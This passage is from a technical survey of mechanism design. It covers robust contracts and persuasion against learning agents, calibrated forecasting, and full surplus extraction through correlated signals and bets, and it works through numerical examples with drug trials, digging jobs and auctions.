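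To find the contract with the best guarantee, let w be the payment for success. The agent works on a group of tasks that she cannot tell apart if the share of moderate tasks in it is above 1/w. The worst signal therefore pools as many moderate tasks as possible with the 20 per cent that are trivial or impossible. If the pool contains a share x of moderate tasks, she shirks on it as long as x/(x + 0.2) is at most 1/w, so x can be as large as 0.2/(w − 1). She works on the other moderate tasks, and the trivial ones succeed anyway. For payments of at least 1.25, the principal's guarantee is

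(2 − w) × (0.9 − 0.2/(w − 1))

This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when w is about 1.47. The table compares this payment with others, with ties broken in the principal's favour except in the last column.

| Payment for success | No signal | She knows each task's difficulty | Worst signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1.25 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| 1.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

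The principal's best case is 0.9, so the cost of informational robustness is about 0.65. The formula in the full version would put this cost at only 0.9 − 0.675 = 0.225. The mistake doesn't affect Theorem 3, but the theorem's guarantee is much weaker in this example than the paper suggests. By paying 1.47, the principal gives up 0.2 of his earnings from an agent without a signal, and his guarantee is only 0.05 higher than if he paid nothing.

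### Can the principal do better?

Camara and colleagues suspect that the bound in Theorem 3 is not tight. One reason is that the best case and the guarantee in their definition of the cost may involve different information structures, although the principal faces only one agent. A policy can have a lower guarantee and still cause the principal less regret.

The drug trial shows the difference. For each trial, the table gives the approval rate without a private signal, the rate the company can guarantee, and its greatest possible regret compared with the best fixed pass-or-fail trial for the same regulator.

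| Trial | Approval rate without a signal | Guaranteed approval rate | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully revealing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Passes a fifth of low-quality drugs | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Passes half of low-quality drugs | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

If the company uses the trial that passes a fifth of the low-quality drugs, its regret is greatest in two opposite cases. In the first, the regulator recognises half of the low-quality drugs and would approve all the others without a trial. With the trial, she approves 40 per cent of drugs instead of 67 per cent. In the second, her signal makes the trial slightly too lenient, so she approves 20 per cent, when she would have approved nearly 47 per cent after a marginally stricter trial. The regret is about 0.27 in both cases, compared with up to 0.33 for the fully revealing trial. A company that wants to limit its regret should therefore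 choose a different trial from one that wants the highest guaranteed approval rate.

The principal could also estimate the quality of the agent's information from her behaviour. He never sees her signal, but after many rounds he can compare her responses with the states. If a regulator's decisions have never reflected information beyond the trial results, the company could stop guarding against signals she does not seem to have. Camara and colleagues suggest that this could support a less conservative kind of robustness, in which the principal learns the quality of whatever information the agent chooses to use.

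But the agent may then pretend to know less than she does. In the work-or-shirk contract, suppose she knows how difficult each task is and the principal wants to find out whether she does. He cannot tell at a payment of 1.25, because informed and uninformed agents succeed at the same tasks. So he offers 1.10 for a while. An uninformed agent would shirk at that payment, but an informed one earns more during the test by working on the moderate tasks. If she works on them, she earns 0.19 per round, and he learns that he can keep the lower payment. If she shirks, she earns only 0.11 per round during the test, but he concludes that she is uninformed and returns to 1.25, where she earns 0.325. A patient agent will therefore shirk during the test to get the higher payment back.

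Such a test makes the mechanism responsive to the agent's behavior, so it is no longer reasonable to assume that the agent has low regret. In a presentation of the paper, Camara and colleagues list mechanisms that learn about the agent's information as an open problem. In the full version, they call for a theory of how agents behave when the principal reacts to what they do.

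## Can weaker assumptions about the agent replace the oracle?

The mechanisms that Camara and colleagues propose for a principal without an oracle need fully calibrated forecasts, which take a very large number of rounds to produce when there are many states. Their mechanism for an uninformed agent also relies on an alignment assumption that neither of the main examples satisfies. Collina and colleagues study the same repeated game but use forecasts that are much easier to produce, and they do not need the alignment assumption in two classes of problems. However, they assume that the agent does not act on information that the principal lacks.

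### A recommendation with every policy

In each round t of their game:

1. The principal forms a forecast πₜ of the state.
2. He chooses a policy pₜ by a fixed rule that depends only on the forecast.
3. He works out which response would be best for the agent if the forecast were correct, and announces it as a recommendation qₜ together with the policy.
4. The agent gives a response rₜ, which may differ from the recommendation.
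5. Both learn the state yₜ.

For example, a company that puts the chance of high quality at 1/3 might run the trial that passes half of the low-quality drugs, and recommend that the regulator approve every drug that passes. The regulator does not see the company's forecast and, as before, ignores her own past responses.

The principal's regret is defined by comparison with a fixed policy. In that comparison, the forecasts stay the same, the recommendations change to suit the fixed policy, and the agent's learner reacts to both.

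### Two conditions on the agent

Collina and colleagues call their rationality condition "no contextual swap regret". It limits the agent's swap regret, with a replacement rule that may also depend on the recommendation. For a small number ε_swap,

max over h of (1/T) Σₜ [U(h(pₜ, qₜ, rₜ), pₜ, yₜ) − U(rₜ, pₜ, yₜ)] ≤ ε_swap

She can achieve this by running a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm for each combination of policy and recommendation.

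The other condition is "no secret information". Take the m rounds with a given policy p and a given recommendation, and let μ be the frequencies of the agent's responses in those rounds. Her payoff should be about the same as if she had drawn each response at random from μ, without regard to the state:

expected value of |(1/m) Σₜ [U(rₜ, p, yₜ) − U(μ, p, yₜ)]| ≤ O(1/√m)

The same must hold for the principal's payoff V.

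Suppose the principal pays 1.25 for success in the work-or-shirk contract and always recommends work, and the agent works on 90 per cent of the tasks. If she shirks at random, she earns 0.125 per task. If she shirks on exactly the impossible tasks, she earns 0.225 per task. Over 100 tasks, the condition allows a difference of order 0.1, so the extra earnings could be luck. Over 10,000 tasks, it allows only a difference of order 0.01, so the extra earnings would violate it.

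Both conditions have to hold under the mechanism and under every fixed policy in the comparison. They follow from a common prior if the agent has no private signal, because she then gives the best response to the true odds and knows nothing that could make her responses track the state. But the conditions do not require her to have a prior. An agent who follows the recommendations has no secret information, because her response is the same in every round with the same policy and recommendation. She also has little swap regret, as long as the principal's forecasts are good enough.

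### Forecasts that are right where it matters

Full calibration has to hold separately for every possible forecast. If probabilities are in steps of 0.1, there are 92,378 possible forecasts with ten states and about 20 million with twenty.

Collina and colleagues observe that most of these distinctions don't affect anyone's behaviour. Suppose the company runs no trial and recommends approval whenever it forecasts at least a 50 per cent chance that the drug is high-quality. It forecasts 55 per cent in half of these rounds and 75 per cent in the other half, but 65 per cent of the drugs are high-quality in both halves. Neither forecast is calibrated, but their average is correct and both lead to the same policy and recommendation. The company therefore correctly predicts the regulator's average payoff from approval, and approval is her best response over these rounds.

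The forecasts only need to be unbiased on two kinds of events. An event of the first kind is the set of rounds in which the principal chooses a particular policy and recommends a particular response. An event of the second kind is the set of rounds in which he would recommend a particular response to one of the fixed policies in the comparison. With ten policies and two responses, there are 40 events, 20 of each kind, regardless of the number of states. An algorithm by Noarov and colleagues keeps the bias small on every event, even if an adversary chooses the states, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and events.

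If the principal treats each forecast as a common prior and picks the policy that would then be best for him, his expected regret is at most

Õ(n√(N₀k/T)) + M₁(ε_swap + ε_neg) + M₂

where n is the number of states, k the number of responses and N₀ the number of fixed policies in the comparison. The number ε_neg limits how far the agent can outperform the best fixed rule from policies and recommendations to responses. This is a weaker requirement than no secret information, but the result also needs a form of alignment, which supplies M₁ and M₂. The principal's loss from the agent's departures from his recommendations may be at most M₁ times what the information in her responses is worth to her, plus a vanishing amount M₂. Camara and colleagues require alignment for every possible prior, whereas this version has to hold only for the learner and the states that the principal actually faces.

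With ten states, ten policies and two responses, the first term falls to 0.1 after about 200,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With forecasts in steps of 0.1, the corresponding term in Camara and colleagues' second theorem takes nearly 10¹⁶ rounds to fall that far.

Newer methods achieve full calibration in fewer rounds. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, constructed a forecaster that picks at random among simpler ones, each of which reports how often every state occurred in some recent window. For a fixed average error e, the number of rounds it needs grows as n to a power of order 1/e², rather than exponentially in n. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced the power to order 1/e. With 100 states and an error of 0.1, again ignoring constants, older methods based on a grid of forecasts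 need 10¹⁰⁰ rounds, Fishelson and Mohri's method needs 10²⁰, and forecasts that are unbiased on 40 events need about 20 million. Peng also proved that very accurate calibration still takes a large number of rounds for any forecaster.

The forecasts that take less computation require the principal to know the agent's payoffs, because he cannot otherwise work out what to recommend. Fully calibrated forecasts would work whatever the agent's payoffs are.

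### Policies without near-ties

Collina and colleagues avoid the alignment assumption by having the principal choose stable policies, under which any response that is nearly as good for the agent as the recommended one is also nearly as good for the principal. A policy is stable under a forecast if every response other than the recommended one either lowers the agent's utility by at least β or lowers the principal's utility by at most γ.

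Under stability, a limit on the agent's mistakes also limits the principal's losses. If the agent has no secret information, her responses in the rounds with a given policy and recommendation are effectively random draws, so each response earns her about its average payoff over all these rounds. Any response that would hurt the principal lowers the agent's payoff by at least β. If her average regret in these rounds is x, she can give such responses in at most a fraction x/β of them.

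A stable policy is useful only if it also earns the principal nearly as much as the alternatives. Collina and colleagues therefore compare it with an optimistic benchmark, the most he could earn from any fixed policy if the agent resolved every near-tie of up to ε in his favour. Let c be the most he loses against this benchmark by insisting on stability, and N the number of policies the mechanism may use. His regret is then at most

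Õ(c + γ + √(N₀k/T) + [ε_swap + n√(Nk/T)]/β + [ε_swap + n√(k/T)]/ε)

A larger β protects him better against the agent's mistakes, but it also raises c.

### Raising the agent's share

Collina and colleagues show how to find such policies for linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the value she produces. The work-or-shirk contract is already linear, because failure is worth nothing and the payment of 1.25 for a success worth 2 is a share of 62.5 per cent. Working produces 1.8 on average and shirking 0.2, so at a share s the agent gains 1.6s − 1 by working instead of shirking.

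Suppose the principal considers shares in steps of one percentage point and wants the agent's best response to be better for her than any alternative by at least 0.03. He first finds the share that would be best for him if she resolved every near-tie of up to 0.03 in his favour. This is 61 per cent, at which working leaves her only 0.024 worse off than not working. He then raises the share one step at a time until her best response has the required margin.

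| Agent's share | Her gain from working | He earns if she works | He earns if she shirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | −0.024 | 0.702 | 0.078 |
| 63% | 0.008 | 0.666 | 0.074 |
| 64% | 0.024 | 0.648 | 0.072 |
| 65% | 0.040 | 0.630 | 0.070 |

He stops at 65 per cent. Compared with the optimistic benchmark he gives up 0.072, but he no longer depends on the agent's goodwill.

With more than two responses, raising the share can move the agent from one near-tie to another. But k responses produce at most k − 1 ties, because a larger share makes the costlier and more productive responses steadily more attractive. If the responses all have different costs, her preference between tied responses strengthens at a definite rate as the share moves away from the tie. The principal therefore never has to raise the share by much. If the share reaches 100 per cent, he earns nothing whatever she does, so the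 contract is trivially stable.

From this construction, Collina and colleagues derive a regret of order T^(−1/8) by letting the margin shrink like T^(−1/4) and the steps between shares like T^(−1/8). A better choice is to let both shrink like T^(−1/5). The mechanism then uses about T^(1/5) different shares, and the agent's regret and the forecasting errors are of order T^(−2/5). Dividing by the margin gives T^(−1/5), so the same theorem guarantees a regret of that order. Halving the bound then takes 32 times as many rounds instead of 256.

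The guarantee compares the principal's payoff only with what other linear contracts would earn. In the earlier example with three levels of effort, the best linear contract earns him 3, whereas the best contract of any kind earns 3.5. Collina and colleagues defend the restriction by noting that linear contracts are common in practice. They also cite Gabriel Carroll's result that linear contracts give the best guarantee to a principal who knows only some of the actions the agent could take.

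### Two-state persuasion

The other class is persuasion with two states, such as high and low quality. Here the principal moves the agent's belief slightly past the point of indifference. The drug company could design its trial so that a pass raises the regulator's belief to 0.55 instead of 0.50. The regulator then approves 61 per cent of drugs instead of 67, but she strictly prefers to approve a drug that passes.

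When good drugs are very rare, even with this trial the regulator does almost as well by rejecting every drug as by approving those that pass. If 1 per cent of drugs are high-quality, about 1.8 per cent pass, and a regulator who wrongly rejected all of those would lose only 0.0018 per drug. The definition of stability allows for this case, because the company would lose at most 0.018.

The regret bound for two-state persuasion is of order T^(−1/10), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The parameters that Collina and colleagues choose already balance the terms of the bound in this case, so different ones would not improve it.

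### Where the approach fails

Some problems have no suitable stable policy. In an example by Collina and colleagues, the agent can produce a value of 1 at a cost of 0.25 or a value of 2 at a cost of 0.50, and the principal can offer her only a 25 or a 50 per cent share. At 25 per cent, she breaks even either way, and the principal earns 0.75 if she produces 1 or 1.5 if she produces 2. At 50 per cent, she clearly prefers to produce 2, and he earns 1. He may regret offering either share, because the other might have earned him more.

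The example depends on the short list of policies. With a share of 26 per cent, the agent would prefer the better response by 0.01 and the principal would earn 1.48. Collina and colleagues leave open which problems have stable policies in general.

They also prove that stable policies are not enough if the agent may have secret information. In their example, moderate and impossible tasks are equally common and come in an unpredictable order. A success is worth 2 and work costs 1, so an uninformed agent who always works produces exactly what her effort costs, and the principal can earn nothing from her. The agent they construct knows the whole sequence, and what she does depends on the first task:

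| First task | Share she insists on | What she does at that share | Principal earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 50% | Works on the moderate tasks only | 0.5 |
| Impossible | 60% | Works on the moderate tasks and a fifth of the impossible ones | 0.4 |

If the principal offers a different share, the agent permanently stops using her knowledge, and he earns almost nothing from then on. In the original construction, she also reacts to his recommendations. He must make his first offer before he sees the first task. Even if he randomizes that offer with the best probabilities, his average regret is about 0.22 in one of the two cases.

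This agent has no swap regret, and she never does noticeably better than an agent who always shirks. At 50 per cent the payment only covers her cost, and at 60 per cent she loses all her gains by working on impossible tasks. To guard against any ordering of the tasks, she switches to a standard learning algorithm if the two kinds of task get too far out of balance. Upper and lower bounds on her regret therefore do not exclude her, but the condition of no secret information does, because her effort depends on the difficulty of the task. At 60 per cent she works on 60 per cent of the tasks and breaks even, but she would lose 0.24 per round if she chose them at random.

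### Does "no secret information" assume the problem away?

The condition largely excludes agents with private signals. In the task that costs the agent 1 or 2, an agent who knows her cost accepts a price of 1.50 exactly when the cost is 1. Her responses track the state perfectly, so she violates the condition. An agent who knows how difficult each task is and works only on the moderate ones also violates it, even though the principal would have profited from her knowledge. Collina and colleagues describe their conditions as strictly weaker than a common prior, which is true only if the agent has no private signals. The conditions do not cover the standard screening model, in which both parties know the odds and the agent also knows her own type.

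An information oracle gives the principal a prediction of the agent's response and the information about the state which that response reveals. Collina and colleagues replace the prediction with a limit on the agent's regret and a policy that makes her best response clear. They assume her response reveals nothing about the state, so they don't replace that information.

The condition also rules out some behaviour that previously only alignment could rule out. Without alignment, Camara and colleagues could not exclude the regulator who approves only the 8.1 per cent of drugs that her signal identifies as high-quality, because the signal is worth almost nothing to her. Collina and colleagues instead compare her with a regulator who makes the same mix of decisions at random. She is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the random regulator, so she has secret information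 in their sense.

An agent with no inside knowledge can violate the condition too. Suppose drugs suddenly improve, and the regulator's learner adapts sooner than the company's forecaster. For a while, the company keeps recommending rejection, but the regulator approves more and more good drugs. Her approvals then track drug quality within the rounds where the company recommends rejection, only because she learns faster. She can always avoid this by following the recommendations, but an agent who really knows more loses by doing so. In the contract that pays 1.25, an agent who can recognise impossible tasks loses 0.1 per round if she works on them as recommended. The condition is therefore least plausible when the information asymmetry between the parties is greatest.

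### Forecasts for agents the principal does not know

Even when the agent has no private signals, the principal may not know what the agent wants or believes. Since 2025, several papers have studied what guarantees a forecaster can give such agents.

*Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) studies a public forecaster who serves any number of agents with unknown payoffs. Each agent treats the forecast as the truth and picks her best response. For example, he might publish forecasts of every drug's effectiveness and safety for regulators who weigh the two differently. For each regulator, the forecasts that lead to a particular response form a polygon, which can be divided into triangles. The forecaster keeps his forecasts unbiased on every possible triangle, so he serves all regulators at once without knowing their polygons. After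 T rounds, an agent with k responses has average swap regret of order √(k/T), up to logarithms, which matches what she would get from a standard algorithm tailored to her own payoffs. With more than two dimensions, the forecaster can achieve a similar rate if he knows an upper limit on k, but the computation takes much longer.

This gives the agent a reason to trust a forecaster who knows nothing about her. It helps the principal less, since the principal must still know the agent's payoffs to predict how she will respond to a new policy. The guarantee also assumes that an agent's payoffs depend on the state in the same way in every round, so it holds for each fixed policy but does not automatically extend to a mechanism that changes its policy with the forecast.

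Other work measures or extends this kind of trust. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) uses a measure introduced by Hu and Wu, the largest swap regret that any agent could have from trusting forecasts of a two-state event. It is zero exactly when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and a principal could use it to tell an agent how much she might lose by trusting them. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (2025) bounds the swap regret of many agents who must also stay within limits over time. One example would be a regulator who may approve only a limited number of unsafe drugs a year.

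The forecasts in these papers are meant to help the agent, but a principal may want to steer her. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lets the principal choose the forecasts that serve him best from among those the agent can safely trust. In one example, an electricity supplier uses weather and demand data to forecast strain on the grid, hoping that households will save energy. The forecasts must be decision-calibrated, meaning unbiased over the cases in which they lead a household to a given response. The supplier learns them from past data, and the amount of data he needs does not depend on the number of possible weather and demand patterns. With a single agent, he does nearly as well as a principal who knows the true distribution and chooses from the same class of forecasts.

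Tang, Fang and colleagues say that they need none of the additional rationality assumptions of Camara and colleagues or Collina and colleagues, because their agent only has to respond to the forecast. But an agent who responds only to the forecast cannot have secret information, so their assumption about her behaviour already rules it out. They also assume that the data come from a fixed distribution and that the principal is better informed than the agent.

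Forecasts of averages can mislead an agent who dislikes risk. An investor, for example, may care about the chance of a large loss as well as the average return, and describing such preferences can require a very large number m of features of the outcome. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if agents always choose their exact best response, even checking whether forecasts are decision-calibrated takes at least on the order of √m observations. If agents instead choose better responses more often than worse ones, and these frequencies change gradually as payoffs change, the number of observations needed does not depend on m, so the principal can need less data.

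Agents may also disagree with each other and with the principal. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) considers a platform that recommends an option to each of a long series of customers. The platform learns only from what customers try, so it sometimes has to recommend an option that looks worse. A customer who uses the platform only once gains nothing from that learning and might refuse the recommendation. Earlier methods for persuading her relied on a common prior that the platform also knew, or at least knew something about.

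Ramalingam and colleagues replace the prior with a guarantee of low swap regret. If the platform has no swap regret, each option it recommends is the best one on average over the times it recommends it. A customer who does not know exactly when she arrives faces this average, so she does well to follow the recommendation if she expects others to do so. Customers can hold conflicting beliefs that the platform does not know, as long as each thinks that every option has some chance of being clearly the best and that the options change slowly. With about a hundred thousand customers, each needs to be unsure of her place in the series by only about 500 either way.

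This gives the principal reason to expect agents to follow his recommendations even though they do not share his beliefs. It works because the agents' disagreements are about the options in general. A customer with a private signal about today's option would no longer care about the average, and one who knew her exact place in the series might be able to tell when the platform was experimenting on her.

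## Can the principal make the agent reveal her information by betting with her?

A principal who shares a common prior with the agent still does not know her private signal, but he can often get her to reveal it if he will later see something correlated with it. He offers her a bet in advance on what he will see, and whether she likes the bet depends on her signal.

### A bet that removes the rent

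Suppose the task that is worth 4 to the principal is a digging job. It costs the agent 1 if the ground is soft and 2 if it is hard. Both are equally likely, and only the agent knows which it is. After the work, a public survey rates the ground good or bad. It rates soft ground good with probability 0.8 and hard ground good with probability 0.4. Both parties know these odds, and neither can influence the result.

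The principal asks the agent for her cost. If she reports 1, he pays her 1. If she reports 2, he pays her 2 and also bets with her on the rating. Under this bet, she pays him 1.5 if the rating is good, and he pays her 1 if it is bad.

| True cost | Report | Pay minus cost | Average result of the bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No bet | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −1 | 0 |
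| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | No bet | −1 |

An honest agent breaks even on the bet on average, while a liar loses exactly what she gains by lying. The information rent disappears, and the principal earns 2.5 on average, as he would if he knew her cost. Economists call this full surplus extraction. The result does not depend on the agent choosing honesty when she is indifferent, because the principal can double the bet. An honest agent would still break even on average, but a liar would lose 1 overall.

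Riordan and Sappington (1988), in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information*, show when a later public signal lets a buyer do as well as if he knew the seller's costs. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel (2006), in *Optimal state-contingent regulation under limited liability*, apply the idea to a regulated firm. If the firm suffers many equipment failures, for example, its technology is probably inefficient, so a regulator can tie the firm's revenue to the number of failures.

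The principal would gain nothing from seeing the survey before naming a price. After a good rating, the chance of soft ground is 2/3, so a price of 1 earns him 2/3 × 3 = 2, the same as a price of 2. After a bad rating, a price of 2 is better. He therefore earns 2 on average, as he would without a survey.

A principal who already has such a signal can still use it for a bet if he keeps it hidden until the agent has chosen. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025) gives an example in which a seller extracts the full surplus from a single buyer by hiding his prediction of what she would pay. But the bet works only if the principal cannot lie about the signal, because otherwise he would always announce the result that wins him the bet. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel cite a proof by Strausz that a principal who receives such information but cannot verify it does not achieve his best outcome.

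### Other agents as the signal

In an auction, the other bidders can take the place of the survey. Cremer and McLean (1985), in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist*, found conditions under which a seller can extract the full surplus this way. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), they identified exactly when he can.

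Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and their values coincide two times out of three. The seller holds a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Each bidder does best by bidding her true value. She gains only if her value is 2 and the other's is 1, so her average gain is 1/3 if her value is 2 and zero if it is 1.

The seller now adds a side payment. Each bidder pays him 2/3 if the other bids 2 and receives 1/3 from him if the other bids 1. For a bidder with a value of 1, this averages out to zero. A bidder with a value of 2 is more likely to face a bid of 2, so she pays 2/3 × 2/3 − 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3 on average, which is her whole expected gain from the auction. Her own bid does not affect the side payment, so she still bids honestly. The seller's average revenue rises from 4/3 to 5/3, which is the average of the higher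 of the two values.

In long relationships, the agent's own later information can serve as the signal. *Full surplus extraction and within-period ex post implementation in dynamic environments* (Noda, 2019) uses the correlation between agents' private information at different times.

### When does a suitable bet exist?

An agent's type is her private information, and her beliefs are the probabilities she assigns to later outcomes. The principal can extract the full surplus, however large the agent's rents would otherwise be, if no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the other types' beliefs. This condition is called convex independence.

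Bets can fail when the probability of a good rating on one kind of ground is an average of the probabilities on the others. Suppose there is also mixed ground, which costs the agent 1.8 and which the survey rates good with probability 0.6, halfway between 0.4 for hard ground and 0.8 for soft. An agent on soft ground could gain 0.8 by claiming that it is mixed. To deter her with a bet that is fair on mixed ground, the principal has to take 1.6 from her after a good rating and pay her 2.4 after a bad one. But any bet that is fair at 0.6 and loses the agent money at 0.8 must make her money at 0.4, and an agent on hard ground would expect to win 0.8 from this one. She would claim that her ground was mixed too, since this would lower her pay by only 0.2.

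If mixed ground cost 1.5 or less, the agent on hard ground would give up at least 0.5 in pay, and the scheme would still work. Riordan and Sappington's conditions allow this kind of exception when the chance of some result rises with the agent's type along a more concave curve than her cost does. The principal could also use a more detailed survey, because almost any odds satisfy convex independence when there are at least as many possible results as types.

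*Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) raises a more basic difficulty. An agent who has not examined the ground, and thinks soft and hard equally likely, also expects a good rating with probability 0.6. Convex independence excludes her, so in effect it assumes that no agent is merely unsure. She does not prevent full extraction in the digging job with two kinds of ground, because her expected cost of 1.5 is also the average of the costs on soft and hard ground. But the paper cites a proof by Strulovici that full extraction is impossible in auctions where some bidders have more informative signals than others.

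The principal needs less to get an honest answer than to remove the agent's rent. In an example from *Elicitability*, a regulator (the principal) asks a drug company what share of patients its drug helps. She then tests the drug on one random patient and pays the company by the quadratic scoring rule, which makes it best for the company to report its true average estimate. With two patients, she can also elicit the variance, which measures how unsure the company is. She cannot elicit the company's median estimate with any finite number of patients. Such payments make honesty worthwhile but give the principal little control over how much an honest agent earns.

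When costs can take any value in a range, *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design* (McAfee and Reny, 1992) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for making the rents arbitrarily small. If the condition holds, then for any ε above zero the principal can write a finite menu of contracts that leaves every type with a rent of at most ε. *Detectability, duality, and surplus extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2022) shows by counterexample that even an infinite menu can fail to remove the rents entirely.

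These results made economists uneasy, because people with private information usually seem to profit from it. McAfee and Reny themselves wrote that the results "cast doubt on the value of the current mechanism design paradigm".

### What if the odds are wrong?

Suppose the survey in fact rates hard ground good with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the agent knows this. An honest agent on hard ground expects to lose 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 on the bet. Her pay only covers her cost, so she refuses the job. The principal earns 3 on soft ground and nothing on hard ground, an average of 1.5. He would have earned 2 by offering a price of 2 without a bet.

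The same happens if the survey's odds are really 0.4 but the agent believes they are 0.5. The scheme therefore needs a common prior about the survey as well as her cost. Economists dispute whether people share priors even about simpler matters.

An error in the other direction is cheaper. If the true probability is 0.3, the honest agent gains 0.25 and the principal still earns 2.38. He can protect himself by making the bet more generous to an honest agent:

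| What he knows about the chance that hard ground is rated good | She loses after good | She wins after bad | He earns if the chance is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In a general version of this problem, Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon's *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) proves that full extraction remains possible when uncertainty about the agent's beliefs is small, but not when it is large. Their definition of full extraction is lenient, since each type's rent only has to be zero under one of the beliefs that type might hold. All three bets in the table meet this definition, although with the last one the principal may earn no more than he would without a survey.

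Bets stop helping when the possible beliefs of the two types overlap. If an agent on either kind of ground might expect a good rating with probability 0.6, any bet that the honest agent always accepts is also acceptable to a liar who holds that belief. Lopomo and colleagues show that with enough overlap the principal can offer only a single contract, and that his best choice can then be a fixed payment, which is closer to the contracts people actually sign.

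### Large stakes

The weaker the correlation, the larger the bet has to be. If the survey rates hard ground good with probability p, the agent must lose (1 − p)/(0.8 − p) after a good rating and win p/(0.8 − p) after a bad one.

| Chance that hard ground is rated good | She loses after good | She wins after bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.79 | 21 | 79 |
| 0.8 | No bet works | No bet works |

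In theory, the principal earns 2.5 at 0.79 and only 2 at 0.8, but few people would risk 21 on a job that pays 2.

In the original bet, the principal never fines the agent, because she still receives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 after a good rating. But she has spent 2 on the work, so she must be able to bear a loss of 1.5. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel's formula for the regulated firm gives the same figure. If she can bear a loss of only L, the principal must shrink the bet and earns 2 + L/3. When p is 0.79 and she can lose at most 1.5, he earns about 2.04. Gary-Bobo and Spiegel find that a regulator facing such a limit on losses also makes high-cost firms produce less than is efficient, to reduce the rent of low-cost ones.

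Risk aversion has a similar effect. An agent who minds a loss twice as much as she values a gain of the same size would refuse the original bet. The principal's best alternative takes 1.35 from her after a good rating and pays her 1.80 after a bad one, which costs him 0.54 on average when the ground is hard. He then earns 2.23 overall. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, reports a general result by Robert that with risk aversion or limits on losses, the seller's profit changes continuously with the prior, so a weak correlation adds little to his profit.

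When the bets are on other agents' reports, the agents can also collude. If the two bidders in the auction agree to always bid 1, the item sells for 1 and the seller pays each of them 1/3, which leaves him with 1/3 instead of 5/3. The same agreement in a plain second-price auction would leave him with 1.

### Agents with the same beliefs and different costs

Neeman argues that even without these complications, full extraction relies on a hidden assumption that agents with different costs hold different beliefs about the later outcome. A bet reveals the agent's beliefs, and the principal can infer her cost from them only if no agent with a different cost shares them.

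Suppose some agents own a better machine and can dig hard ground at a cost of 1. Such an agent expects a good rating with probability 0.4, like any other agent on hard ground, so no bet on the survey can separate her from an agent whose cost is 2. She therefore claims a cost of 2 and keeps a rent of 1. If one agent in ten is on hard ground with a better machine, four in ten are on soft ground and the other five have a cost of 2, this rent reduces the principal's earnings from 2.5 to 2.4.

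The damage can be much greater when many agents have to act together. Neeman considers a group that decides whether to fund a public good by voluntary contributions. The cost rises at least in proportion to the size of the group, and each member may value the good at nothing, whatever she believes about the others. Once the organiser knows everybody's beliefs, the members' remaining private information is independent, so bets cannot reveal it. In a large group, most members barely affect the decision, so they gain by claiming the good is worth nothing to them. Neeman proves that the probability of funding the good falls to zero as the group grows, even if everybody would be far better off with it.

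Theorists disagree about how typical such cases are. Neeman cites an argument by Bergemann and Morris that an arbitrarily small change, such as giving one agent in a thousand a better machine, can turn any model into such a case. *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design* (Heifetz and Neeman, 2006) considers families of priors that contain every mixture of their members. It shows that if beliefs fail to determine preferences under even one prior in such a family, full extraction is impossible under almost all priors in the family.

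Other papers reach the opposite conclusion by defining "almost all" differently. Lopomo and colleagues report that Barelli found models in which beliefs determine preferences to be typical in a topological sense, as did Chen and Xiong. Whether models are typical in this sense depends on which models count as close to one another. *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* reaches a similar conclusion for agents who derive their beliefs from the information they have, as long as they form beliefs about a rich enough set of things.

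Both sides can be right, because a set can be typical in one sense and negligible in the other. A principal needs to know how much rent the agent keeps, which may be very little near a model with full extraction. If only one agent in a thousand has the better machine, the principal loses 0.001 per job. Chen and Xiong later supported this view by proving that certain mechanisms that extract all but ε under one prior also do so under every prior close enough to it. But Neeman's public good example shows that small rents can prevent cooperation in a large group.

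### Replacing the known prior with samples

Sometimes the principal doesn't know the odds but has data from similar jobs. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2014) shows that the principal can do better by making the samples part of the bet than by estimating the odds first and then designing the bet, which can waste most of the data's value.

Suppose the survey rates hard ground good with a probability of either 0.4 or 0.6. The agent knows which, but the principal does not. Without data, a bet that the honest agent accepts in both cases may earn him only 2. But he can also obtain the survey's rating of one other site that he knows to be hard, after the agent has made her report. If she reports a cost of 2, he pays her 2 and adds this bet:

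| | Other site rated good | Other site rated bad |
|---|---|---|
| Her site rated good | She loses 3 | She loses 0.5 |
| Her site rated bad | She wins 7 | She loses 3 |

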